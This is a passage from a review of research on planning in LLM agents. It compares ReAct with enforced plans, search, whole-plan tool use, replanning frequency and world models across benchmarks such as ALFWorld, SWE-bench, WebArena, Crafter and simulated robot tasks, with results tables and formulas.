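| WebArena, DeepSeek | 45.5% | 45.2% | 59.4% | 58.0% | 53.7% | Not reported |
| WebArena, Qwen | 33.2% | 38.6% | 54.8% | 57.7% | 39.5% | Not reported |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek | 38.4% | 41.0% | 51.3% | 40.0% | 44.2% | 53.8% |
| SWE-bench, Qwen | 17.9% | 30.4% | 38.1% | 29.6% | 33.0% | 44.9% |

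Extra attempts explain little of DeepSeek's gain in ALFWorld, since search still beat three ReAct attempts by 39 points. They explain half of Qwen's gain, leaving a lead of 13 points. (The paper's main text gives slightly smaller ALFWorld margins than its results table.) On WebArena, search with a fallible judge did about as well as three ReAct attempts would have done with a perfect one, although search averaged nearly four attempts. Search had no advantage on SWE-bench, and the differences on Mind2Web were less than one point.

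Hierarchical plans allow a cleaner comparison because they don't depend on repeated attempts. Using them everywhere would have beaten ReAct in ten of the twelve combinations, all except DeepSeek and Qwen on Mind2Web. When both agents had three attempts, planning with DeepSeek still led ReAct by 36 points on ALFWorld. On SWE-bench, giving both agents three attempts instead of one cut planning's lead by more than half, from 5.8 points to 2.5 with DeepSeek and from 15.1 to 6.8 with Qwen.

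Retries also explain why having several types of plan seemed useful. In ALFWorld, at least one of DeepSeek's three single-attempt types (predefined, sequential and hierarchical) succeeded in 90% of games, while running the hierarchical type three times succeeded in 96%. A designer with a fixed number of attempts would have gained more by repeating one good method than by switching between methods.

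The ReAct baseline in ALFWorld was unusually weak, solving only 44% of the games. In the MAP experiments, which used a different prompt, harness and step limit, even the small Qwen3-4B did better as a ReAct agent, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 97%. A planner has much more room to improve on the 44% baseline than on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### What the enforced plans changed

The model did not always have to follow the enforced plans. The harness decided which part of the plan the model saw, but in ALFWorld and SWE-bench the prompts for predefined, hierarchical and search plans described that part as a hint that the model should ignore if the task required something else. Only the prompt for sequential plans lacked this instruction.

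Completing the plan was also a poor guide to success. With DeepSeek in ALFWorld, sequential agents completed every step of every plan but solved 63% of the games. They could revise their plans along the way, which makes a plan easier to complete. Hierarchical agents completed the whole plan in 37% of games but solved 84%. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's hierarchical agents completed about two of the fourteen planned steps per problem but were still its most successful agent type.

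So the gain from enforcement can't come only from following a plan. A hierarchical worker receives the original task, its place in the plan and one small action, whereas a ReAct agent has a growing record of everything it has done. The worker also sees the overall goal again each time. The shorter context and the repeated goal would both help an agent with limited working memory, even if the plan contained no useful foresight.

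The budgets weren't fully equal either. Hierarchical plans and search generally used more tokens and model calls than the other methods. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the results, because with DeepSeek and Qwen in ALFWorld, search solved more games than hierarchical plans while using fewer tokens. Oota and colleagues kept the model and tools fixed, but they didn't give a ReAct agent the same number of tokens as a hierarchical one.

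### When a plan in the prompt does help

Programming agents can benefit from a plan they are not forced to follow. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a harness for fixing software bugs. (This group is separate from the Liu-led team behind MAP.) The harness's standard prompt contains a four-part plan: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the code, and check the fix. The team removed this plan, changed it in several ways, or repeated it every five steps, in runs with GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small.

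Removing the plan lowered the success rate, while repeating it made agents follow it more closely and succeed more often. Agents did worse with a poor plan than with none. Removing one part of the standard plan hurt performance even when agents usually skipped that part. Adding sensible parts, such as running the existing tests first, could also hurt performance if they didn't fit how the model normally worked.

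Liu and colleagues scored how closely each run followed the plan by combining three fractions:

compliance = (coverage × order × focus)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of the planned parts that the agent attempted. Order is the share that it began in the right sequence. Focus falls below 1 if the agent does kinds of work that the plan doesn't mention. An agent that tries to reproduce the bug before looking for the relevant code, but otherwise follows the plan, scores 1 for coverage, 3/4 for order and 1 for focus, which gives an overall compliance score of 0.91. Successful runs tended to have higher compliance, though this may be because easy problems let agents work in a more orderly way. The program and two human annotators agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.99, but they only had to say which part of the plan a single action belonged to, which is much easier than judging whether a whole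 run followed a plan.

These results are compatible with those of Oota and colleagues because the two studies tested different kinds of plan. People wrote the SWE-agent plan as a general procedure for every bug, whereas the model wrote the plans in Oota and colleagues' study, each for a specific task. Oota and colleagues also blocked agents from running tests, which removed two of the four activities in the SWE-agent plan. Reminders helped, which suggests that a plan in the prompt can lose its influence as the record grows, again a problem of working memory.

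Very weak models may need training before a plan helps. In *HiPER* (2026), an untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B model solved 8.3% of ALFWorld games with a ReAct prompt and 2.9% with a prompt that asked it to plan and then act. After reinforcement learning, the planning prompt scored 13.1 points higher than the ReAct prompt with one training method and 4.4 points higher with another.

### Whole plans against single steps

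Otani and colleagues came closer to changing only one thing. Both of their agents answered questions by calling tools that search a database or Wikipedia. One listed all its tool calls before making any, and if a call failed, it wrote a new list for the rest of the task. The other chose one call at a time. The prompts were otherwise the same, including the tool descriptions and ten worked examples. Each agent could make up to 30 tool calls and retry up to eight times after failures.

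The test had 929 questions from KQA Pro, 1,115 from three other database collections, and 1,000 based on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. To make the HotpotQA tasks broader, the team joined up to five unrelated questions into one. The table shows simple averages over the five question sets.

| Model | Accuracy, whole plan | Accuracy, one step at a time | Input tokens, whole plan | Input tokens, one step at a time |
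|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.7% | 68.1% | 21,600 | 47,100 |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.7% | 75.0% | 16,200 | 44,700 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 69.5% | 71.6% | 17,000 | 34,600 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 77.2% | 69.1% | 16,400 | 52,700 |

Whole plans and working one step at a time gave accuracies within four points of each other in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. Whole plans were more accurate with Gemini-3-Flash on GrailQA (by 15.4 points) and GraphQ (by 17.2). Working one step at a time was more accurate with Qwen3 on HotpotQA, by 9.8 points.

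Whole plans needed between a third and a half as many input tokens on average, because a step-by-step agent sends the tool descriptions and its growing history to the model before every tool call. The saving was largest on KQA Pro, which has 27 tools, and smallest on HotpotQA, which has two. The step-by-step agent wrote fewer output tokens with every model except GPT-5-mini, but output was a small part of the total.

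To test whether planning helped more on complicated questions, Otani and colleagues fitted a logistic regression:

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β_d·d + β_b·b + x·(β_s + β_ds·d + β_bs·b) + controls

Here d and b are the question's depth and breadth in standard deviations from the average, and x is 1 for the step-by-step agent and 0 for the planner. The controls account for differences such as question type. If β_ds is below zero, the step-by-step agent's accuracy falls faster than the planner's as chains of dependent calls get longer. β_bs measures the same difference for breadth.

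Both agents did worse on deeper and broader questions. For GPT-4.1-mini on KQA Pro, β_d was −0.646, so an extra standard deviation of depth cut the planner's odds of success by almost half. But the two agents usually declined at similar rates. Of the 24 estimates of β_ds and β_bs, 17 were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Six of the other seven favoured whole plans. Planning may therefore have helped some models on complicated questions, but its effect was small compared with that of complexity.

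### Cheaper but no more accurate

In most cases, agents that wrote out the whole chain of steps in advance did not do noticeably better on deep questions. They should have if choosing one step at a time was what caused the failures. Planning reduced the resources needed to answer questions but didn't close the accuracy gap between simple and complicated ones. A designer could use the saved resources for a second attempt, which might raise accuracy with the same total resources, but the study didn't test this.

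Step-by-step feedback wasn't much of an advantage either. When the team made the tools less forgiving, by requiring exact database names or returning only the top search result, the step-by-step and whole-plan agents usually lost similar amounts of accuracy. The exception was Gemini-3-Flash, which lost 17.8 points on GraphQ when working step by step and 7.8 with whole plans.

Gemini's trouble seems to have come largely from repeating calls. Working step by step on HotpotQA, it repeated a call with the same arguments in 45.5% of tasks, compared with 5.9% when it planned ahead. With only the top search result available, these shares rose to 66.9% and 13.9%. In one step-by-step run, its search for the occupations of the director John Schlesinger failed, and it immediately repeated the search. The planner had to rewrite the rest of its plan after each failure, and it moved on to the other director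 in the question before trying a different search for Schlesinger.

Otani and colleagues suggest that having to write a complete new plan makes a model less likely to repeat a failed call. If so, some of Gemini's gain came from repeating fewer failed calls, and such repetition is a problem of execution more than of foresight. But repetition doesn't always lower accuracy. GPT-5-mini repeated calls in 39.5% of HotpotQA tasks when it worked step by step and 6.3% when it planned, but its accuracy was almost the same.

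These tasks suit a planner because the question usually determines which calls are needed. A search also doesn't change the database, so a bad call can't ruin the task as a bad push can in Sokoban. The worked examples resembled each question, so the step-by-step agent had a good idea of the whole procedure before it started. The result therefore applies to well-defined questions about stable data, as the team acknowledges.

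### LUMINA: supplying one ability at a time

An enforced plan can change what the agent remembers as well as what it intends to do. Rakhsha and colleagues separated these effects in LUMINA, where a program can supply a perfect planning hint, an exact account of the current state or a trimmed history before each action:

context = trim(history + planning hint + current state)

The team could switch each kind of help on or off, but it trimmed the history only when it also supplied the state, because otherwise the agent couldn't have known what had happened. This gave six versions of the same ReAct agent to compare. The worked examples in the prompt included the same kinds of help as the test, because models did worse when the two didn't match.

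The three games are difficult in different ways. In ListWorld, the list game, the agent has to work from left to right. Suppose it has to turn [7, 3, 9, 4] into [3, 4]. After it removes the 7, the 9 moves from position 2 to position 1 (counting from zero). If the agent still uses position 2, it removes the 4 and loses. In TreeWorld, the tree search, it has to remember which branches it hasn't opened. In GridWorld, it sees the whole map but has a limited number of moves, and falling into a hole uses up three extra moves.

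The Qwen3 models (2025) benefited most from a trimmed history in ListWorld, an exact account of the state in TreeWorld, and planning hints in GridWorld. A ListWorld agent can easily see that the 9 must be removed but has trouble tracking where it is. A TreeWorld agent must keep returning to branches it left earlier, and a GridWorld agent must choose a route around the holes. An account of the state added little in GridWorld, since the game already reports the agent's position after every move. Trimming the history made GridWorld results worse, perhaps because the agent could no longer see where it had come from.

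To compare models of different sizes, Rakhsha and colleagues gave larger models longer tasks, so that every model started from a similar success rate, about 30% in ListWorld and TreeWorld and about 75% in GridWorld. Planning hints then helped small and large models by similar amounts. Trimming the history helped the 4B and 8B models but harmed the 14B and 32B ones, while an exact account of the state helped the larger models more. Other models showed the same contrast in ListWorld. Gemma 3 models gained a lot from an account of the state and a trimmed history, whereas GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, did slightly worse when its history was trimmed.

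The gain from planning hints is a rough upper limit on what a real planner would add, because the hints are always correct and up to date. A plan the model writes itself can be wrong from the start, and even a correct one goes out of date after a mistake. If perfect hints help little in a game like ListWorld, a better planner won't fix the agent's failures there.

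## Whether planning helps in an environment the agent does not know

An agent planning in an unfamiliar kitchen has to guess. Suppose it must heat some leftover soup and serve it, and writes a plan before looking around: take the soup from the fridge, take a bowl from the cupboard, pour the soup into the bowl, heat it in the microwave, and put it on the table. The soup may not be in the fridge. The cupboard may be locked, which the plan doesn't account for because the agent hasn't discovered it yet. The bowl may crack in the microwave and ruin the soup, which the agent can't undo.

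Suppose a plan works only if three guesses about the environment are right, and the agent never revises it. If each guess independently has a 0.8 chance of being right, the plan works 0.8³ = 51% of the time, even if the agent carries out every step perfectly. If a task has three subtasks, each with its own plan of this kind, all three plans work only 0.8⁹ = 13% of the time. Wrong guesses can therefore compound as the number of subtasks grows, just as execution errors do.

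Replanning recovers part of this loss. Suppose the agent notices a wrong guess and works around it nine times in ten, for instance by looking for the soup in the freezer. Each of the first two guesses is then either right or repaired with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98. The agent can't repair the third guess once the bowl has cracked, so its probability stays at 0.8 and overall success is 77%. To improve on that, the agent has to check the bowl before heating it, perhaps by reading the label underneath. If it can find another bowl nine times in ten when the first isn't microwave-safe, overall success rises to 94%.

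| Strategy | One task, three guesses | Three tasks, nine guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 51% | 13% |
| Replanning after a failure | 77% | 45% |
| Replanning, and checking each bowl first | 94% | 83% |

Repairs and checks take extra actions, so an agent with a tight step limit may gain less from them. Replanning after a failure doesn't help if the failure is silent, as when the altered calendar program stored meetings without participants. If there is no soup in the house, the agent should say so and stop. A ReAct agent has these problems too, because even though it makes its guesses one at a time, it will crack the same bowl if it doesn't check.

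### A fixed plan on collapsing boxes

*Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling* (Jia, Kawaharazuka and Okada, 2026) tested a fixed plan on the monkey-banana problem, an old exercise in robot planning in which a monkey must move and climb boxes to reach a banana on a platform. In the easy version, one small box is enough. In the medium version, the monkey climbs a small box and then a large one. The hard version has two platforms, and the monkey must carry a small box onto the first to reach the second, so the agent has to think ahead.

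The team then broke some of the assumptions that classical planners rely on. In one set of scenes, the agent can't see the size of any box beyond the monkey's reach. In another, a box may collapse under the monkey and permanently lose 30% to 50% of its height. A third set has both problems.

The fixed-plan agent, MLDT, writes a three-level plan from the starting position, keeps it in its prompt and never revises it. The ReAct agent reasons before every action, and a basic agent neither plans nor reasons. Each agent attempted each scene 100 times, with a limit of 300 steps and the option of giving up. The table shows success on the easy, medium and hard versions, in that order.

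| Scenes | Basic agent | Fixed plan | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | 99%, 86%, 0% | 98%, 85%, 0% | 99%, 87%, 53% |
| Distant boxes unknown | 100%, 66%, 0% | 96%, 60%, 0% | 99%, 86%, 50% |
| Boxes may collapse | 94%, 30%, 0% | 94%, 40%, 0% | 100%, 57%, 33% |
| Both problems | 97%, 3%, 0% | 98%, 12%, 0% | 99%, 68%, 18% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that the fixed plan's success rate fell to nearly zero because a static plan can't cope with uncertainty. The medium scenes are better evidence for this than the hard ones. When medium scenes had both hidden information and collapsing boxes, the fixed plan's success fell from 85% to 12%, while ReAct's fell only from 87% to 68%. The hard scenes don't show that uncertainty was the cause, because the fixed plan also failed every time in their classic version, where nothing is hidden and no box collapses. In the easy scenes, the fixed plan still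 solved at least 94% when those assumptions were broken.

But the basic agent, which had no plan to go out of date, fell from 86% to 3% success in the same scenes. Unlike the ReAct agent, neither the basic agent nor the fixed-plan agent reasoned before each action, so the lack of reasoning may explain the drop better than the plan's rigidity does. Averaged over all 15 scenes, including three with two bananas, the fixed plan added less than two percentage points to the basic agent's success.

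The fixed-plan agent did give up sooner. In the hard scene with both problems, its attempts lasted an average of 23 steps and one minute, compared with 120 steps and 31 minutes for ReAct. Failing quickly is useful if the agent can try again. Jia and colleagues calculate the expected time to a first success as

t_success + (1/r − 1) × t_failure

where r is the success rate and the two times are the averages for successful and failed attempts. In the medium scene with collapsing boxes, this came to 113 seconds for the fixed plan and 1,371 for ReAct, even though ReAct succeeded more often. The calculation assumes that every attempt starts with undamaged boxes, which a robot in a real building wouldn't get.

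### Three planners in a simulated house

More elaborate planners can revise their plans, but they don't necessarily beat ReAct. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues, 2026) compared three designs on seven household tasks in a simulator. In one task, a robot must turn off the bedroom lights and bring a full jug of water to a living-room table. All three designs used GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model, and the same twelve robot skills.

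The ReAct agent chose one skill at a time, using camera images, its action history and a description of the house. In VLM-TAMP, a vision-language model wrote subgoals, and a conventional planning program with handwritten rules turned them into sequences of skills. If a skill failed, the program replanned or the model revised the subgoals. Tru-POMDP kept a weighted set of hypotheses about the goal and the locations of unseen objects. It discarded hypotheses that conflicted with new observations and used lookahead to choose each action.

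The team varied what the robot believed at the start. Its memory could be accurate, lack some relevant facts, or be out of date. They also varied the house itself:

- Every object is present and easy to reach.
- An acceptable substitute replaces an object.
- An object is missing and has no substitute. (The robot is then judged only on the rest of the task.)
- An object is inside a closed container.
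- Irrelevant objects are present as distractions.

For example, the robot might remember the jug being on the dining table when it is actually in the fridge. Not every variation suited every task, which left 90 combinations. Each planner attempted each combination five times.

Each efficiency score below is the share of requirements met, multiplied by the ratio of a human's action count to the robot's, capped at 1. The last five rows give the share of all attempts in which each problem occurred.

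| Measure | ReAct | VLM-TAMP | Tru-POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task completed | 45% | 32% | 33% |
| Requirements met | 72% | 51% | 56% |
| Efficiency, accurate memory | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Efficiency, incomplete memory | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Efficiency, outdated memory | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Object found but not delivered | 12.9% | 34.9% | 30.4% |
| Object put in the wrong place | 29.3% | 26.9% | 11.1% |
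| Action attempted too early, such as grasping from out of reach | 46.0% | 13.8% | 23.1% |
| Same actions repeated | 2.4% | 30.2% | 41.1% |
| Unnecessary actions | 26.2% | 18.4% | 52.4% |

ReAct did best overall, but its lead was largest when the robot knew the house. Its efficiency score was 0.32 above the next-best planner's with accurate memory, but only 0.05 above with outdated memory. ReAct's score fell by 18.8 points out of 100 when an object was hidden in a container and by 14.0 when one was removed, in each case the largest drop of the three planners. When an object was missing, ReAct sometimes kept returning to places it had already searched. The experiment therefore doesn't show that acting one step at a time is especially suited to unfamiliar environments.

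VLM-TAMP's typical failure was different. It sometimes finished its list of subgoals and stopped before the task was complete, because finishing the list didn't trigger a check of the overall goal. Distractions raised its score by 13.1 points and substitutes raised it by 9.9, and Muriki and colleagues don't know why.

Tru-POMDP spent many actions on needless exploration and repetition. In 17.8% of its attempts, it stopped before acting because it had produced no usable hypotheses about the goal. Without those attempts, its success rate would be about 40%, much closer to ReAct's 45%, although the excluded attempts may have been unusually hard. Much of its deficit may therefore come from this version, which the team had adapted to the simulator, rather than from planning under uncertainty in general. The published results don't separate tasks by their number of subtasks, so they can't show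 whether any planner's advantage changes as tasks get longer.

An older experiment also found no advantage for a separate planner. *DISCOVERYWORLD* (Jansen, Côté and colleagues, 2024) contains 120 simulated science tasks in which an agent must form and test hypotheses, such as finding out why colonists on another planet are falling ill. With GPT-4o, a ReAct agent completed 38% of the easy tasks, 18% of the normal ones and 18% of the hardest, while a plan-and-execute agent completed 18%, 18% and 15%.

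That planner wrote one step at a time, based on how earlier steps had gone, and passed each step to a ReAct agent with a fresh record, so the result is not evidence about fixed plans. There were 40 tasks at each level, so the difference on the hardest tasks is a single task. The planner also did worse outside scientific discovery, completing 44% of simple exercises such as measuring an object or going through doors, compared with 60% for ReAct.

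### How often to replan

A plan becomes less useful as the agent moves and learns more, which is a reason to replan often. But an agent that keeps changing its mind may never finish anything. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, express this as a comparison of benefits and costs. The benefit of replanning is the expected improvement in future reward from replacing the old plan:

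A_plan = E[V(new plan) − V(old plan)]

The cost of replanning is the sum of the tokens used, the delay and the instability it causes. Instability is modeled as k × f × (1 − Q), where f is how often the agent replans, Q is the average quality of its plans and k is a constant. Frequent replanning is therefore most harmful when the plans are poor. An agent should replan when the benefit exceeds the cost, although in practice it can't calculate either exactly.

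The team tested this in Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and survives attacks. Each game has a new map, and the agent sees only the area around it. Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, played 100 games at each planning frequency, without additional training.

| Planning frequency | Reward | Output tokens per game |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
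| Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning at every step used more than three times as many tokens as planning every four steps but earned less reward, barely more than never planning. In a second game, where the agent searches for a target in a partly visible network, the agent that planned at every step also backtracked the most. Paglieri and colleagues describe ReAct as planning at every step, but their agent wrote a new high-level plan each time, while a ReAct thought is often just a note about the next action. Ordinary ReAct agents may therefore be more stable than theirs.

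The best planning frequency varied across models and tasks. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, did worse in Crafter the more often it planned. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in the network game when it planned at most about once, probably because the game was easy for it. On web tasks, Plan-and-Act gained from replanning after every action, perhaps because its trained planner wrote plans good enough that frequent replanning did no harm.

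Telling models to plan only when necessary didn't work reliably, because they tended to plan either always or never. So Paglieri and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to decide when to plan. They first had it imitate 1,024 games played by the 70B model, which had planned every 2 to 12 steps, and then used reinforcement learning. They trained a comparison model on the same games with the plans removed.

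| Training | Reward without plans | Reward when free to plan |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.286 | 0.343 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 0.298 | 0.387 |

The fully trained 8B model slightly outscored the 70B model's best result while using 85% fewer tokens. During reinforcement learning, it came to plan less often and write shorter plans. When the model had no examples to imitate, however, being free to plan lowered its reward. When the team penalized planning tokens, the agent planned less without losing much reward, perhaps because it had learned to make good choices without writing out a plan.

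The training also taught the agent how Crafter works, so by the end only the maps were unfamiliar. The trained agent still never reached the game's diamonds with its own plans, but it did with plans that a person wrote, after about 20 attempts.

### Lookahead when the effects of actions are unknown

FLARE's lookahead works only if someone supplies the effects of each action. In an unfamiliar environment, the agent has to learn these effects from experience by building a world model, a program that predicts the next observation from the history and a proposed action.

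Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, trained language models to do this in text environments. (This is not the Li-led team behind Consistent Plan-Act.) They used 40,000 recorded runs from each of three games and 70,000 from the shopping site WebShop. They measured how often the predicted observation exactly matched the real one. They also let agents complete whole tasks inside the world model, then replayed their actions in the real environment. The last column is the success rate of these replays divided by the success rate of agents that acted in the real environment from the start.

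| Environment | Exact predictions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three examples | Exact predictions, trained Qwen2.5-7B | Replay success relative to real play, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| ScienceWorld | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 56.7% | 79.1% | 0.67 |

Whole runs planned inside the trained model mostly worked in the real games too, but worked much less often in WebShop, where the model couldn't reliably predict search results. Starting runs with real search results raised the ratio for GPT-4o as the agent from 0.56 to nearly 1. An agent can therefore make its predictions more reliable by looking up the facts it can't infer.

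In the ALFWorld and ScienceWorld experiments, the world model received a full description of the starting state, which in ALFWorld can include the contents of closed drawers. The model had learned what happens when the agent opens a fridge, but it didn't have to predict what was inside. The results therefore don't show that an agent can predict what it will find in an unfamiliar room.

Prediction errors can build up because each prediction becomes part of the input to the next. The survey *World Models* (2026) cites a mathematical result in which the gap between predicted and actual reward grows in proportion to both the error per step and the number of steps predicted. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) measured how prediction error grows in a visual world model and compared it with the error from assuming that nothing would move.

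| Planner steps predicted | Environment steps | Error relative to assuming no movement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6.6% |
| 5 | 25 | 9.0% |
| 10 | 50 | 15.2% |
| 15 | 75 | 18.9% |

The error nearly tripled as the predictions became fifteen times longer, so it grew gradually. A low average error doesn't guarantee good plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a visual world model. When the goal was far away, the two versions with the most accurate one-step predictions produced plans that did worse than random actions.

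Some details in a prediction matter far more than others. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) points out that a predicted shopping page can be nearly perfect and still make an agent fail if it omits the product the agent wants. Planners can reduce this risk by predicting only a few steps ahead. They can also compare several world models and trust them less when they disagree, as *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) recommends.

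A world model can be useful even if it predicts just one important step. In WebShop, checking out ends the task, so a wrong purchase is final. Li and colleagues let agents simulate the checkout first and continue shopping if the world model predicted failure. With up to two checks, GPT-4 Turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3%, GPT-5's from 51.0% to 53.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 61% to 62%. More checks didn't always help, and with up to 50, GPT-4 Turbo's success rate was 25.6%. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checks change the agent's context and lead it into situations that the world model predicts less well.

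The agent also has to use the predictions sensibly. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found that agents with access to a world model hesitated, overanalysed and misread the simulations. But *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026) reports that agents succeeded more often when they adjusted how far ahead they looked according to their progress, so some of these difficulties may come from how the agent uses the model.

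### Plans that include finding out

Defenders of planning can reply that these experiments count against rigid plans and particular planners. A good plan for an unfamiliar kitchen would include looking in the freezer if the soup isn't in the fridge, and reading the label on the bowl before heating it. MAP succeeds by exploring first, which suggests that setting aside actions to gather information is worthwhile, although MAP has no explicit plan.

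Jia and colleagues provide some evidence for the reply. They built an agent that could choose when to reason, keep notes, and call a planner for a new plan at any time, and they tested it with and without the planner. The table shows success on the five hardest scenes.

| Scene | ReAct | Notes, no planner | Notes and planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both problems, medium | 68% | 72% | 89% |
| Classic, hard | 53% | 39% | 66% |
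| Distant boxes unknown, hard | 50% | 32% | 56% |
| Boxes may collapse, hard | 33% | 22% | 50% |
| Both problems, hard | 18% | 24% | 32% |

Adding the planner raised average success on these scenes from 38% to 59%. Average token use hardly changed, going from 5.8 million to 6.0 million per attempt. ReAct averaged 44% with 5.5 million tokens. So planning can help in an environment with hidden facts and irreversible changes, if the agent can ask for a new plan. But the planner helped just as much in the classic hard scene, where nothing was hidden, so its benefit may have come from better foresight rather than better information gathering.

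Tru-POMDP did worse than ReAct even though it represents its uncertainty explicitly and can plan to explore, which is evidence against the reply. Its wasted actions show that an agent also has to judge which facts are worth finding out and when to stop looking. Muriki and colleagues plan to build systems that decide when to gather information, revise the plan or give up.

The more often a planner observes its environment and replans, the harder it is to distinguish from a ReAct agent. In their survey *The Horizon Gap*, Chen and colleagues argue that how much an agent should commit to in advance depends on how predictable its environment is. Planning all tool calls in advance worked as well as proceeding step by step on well-defined questions about stable data, but they note that no one has yet cleanly tested whether predictability makes the difference. Such a test would need to vary only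 how much the agent knows at the start, with the same tasks, model and budget.
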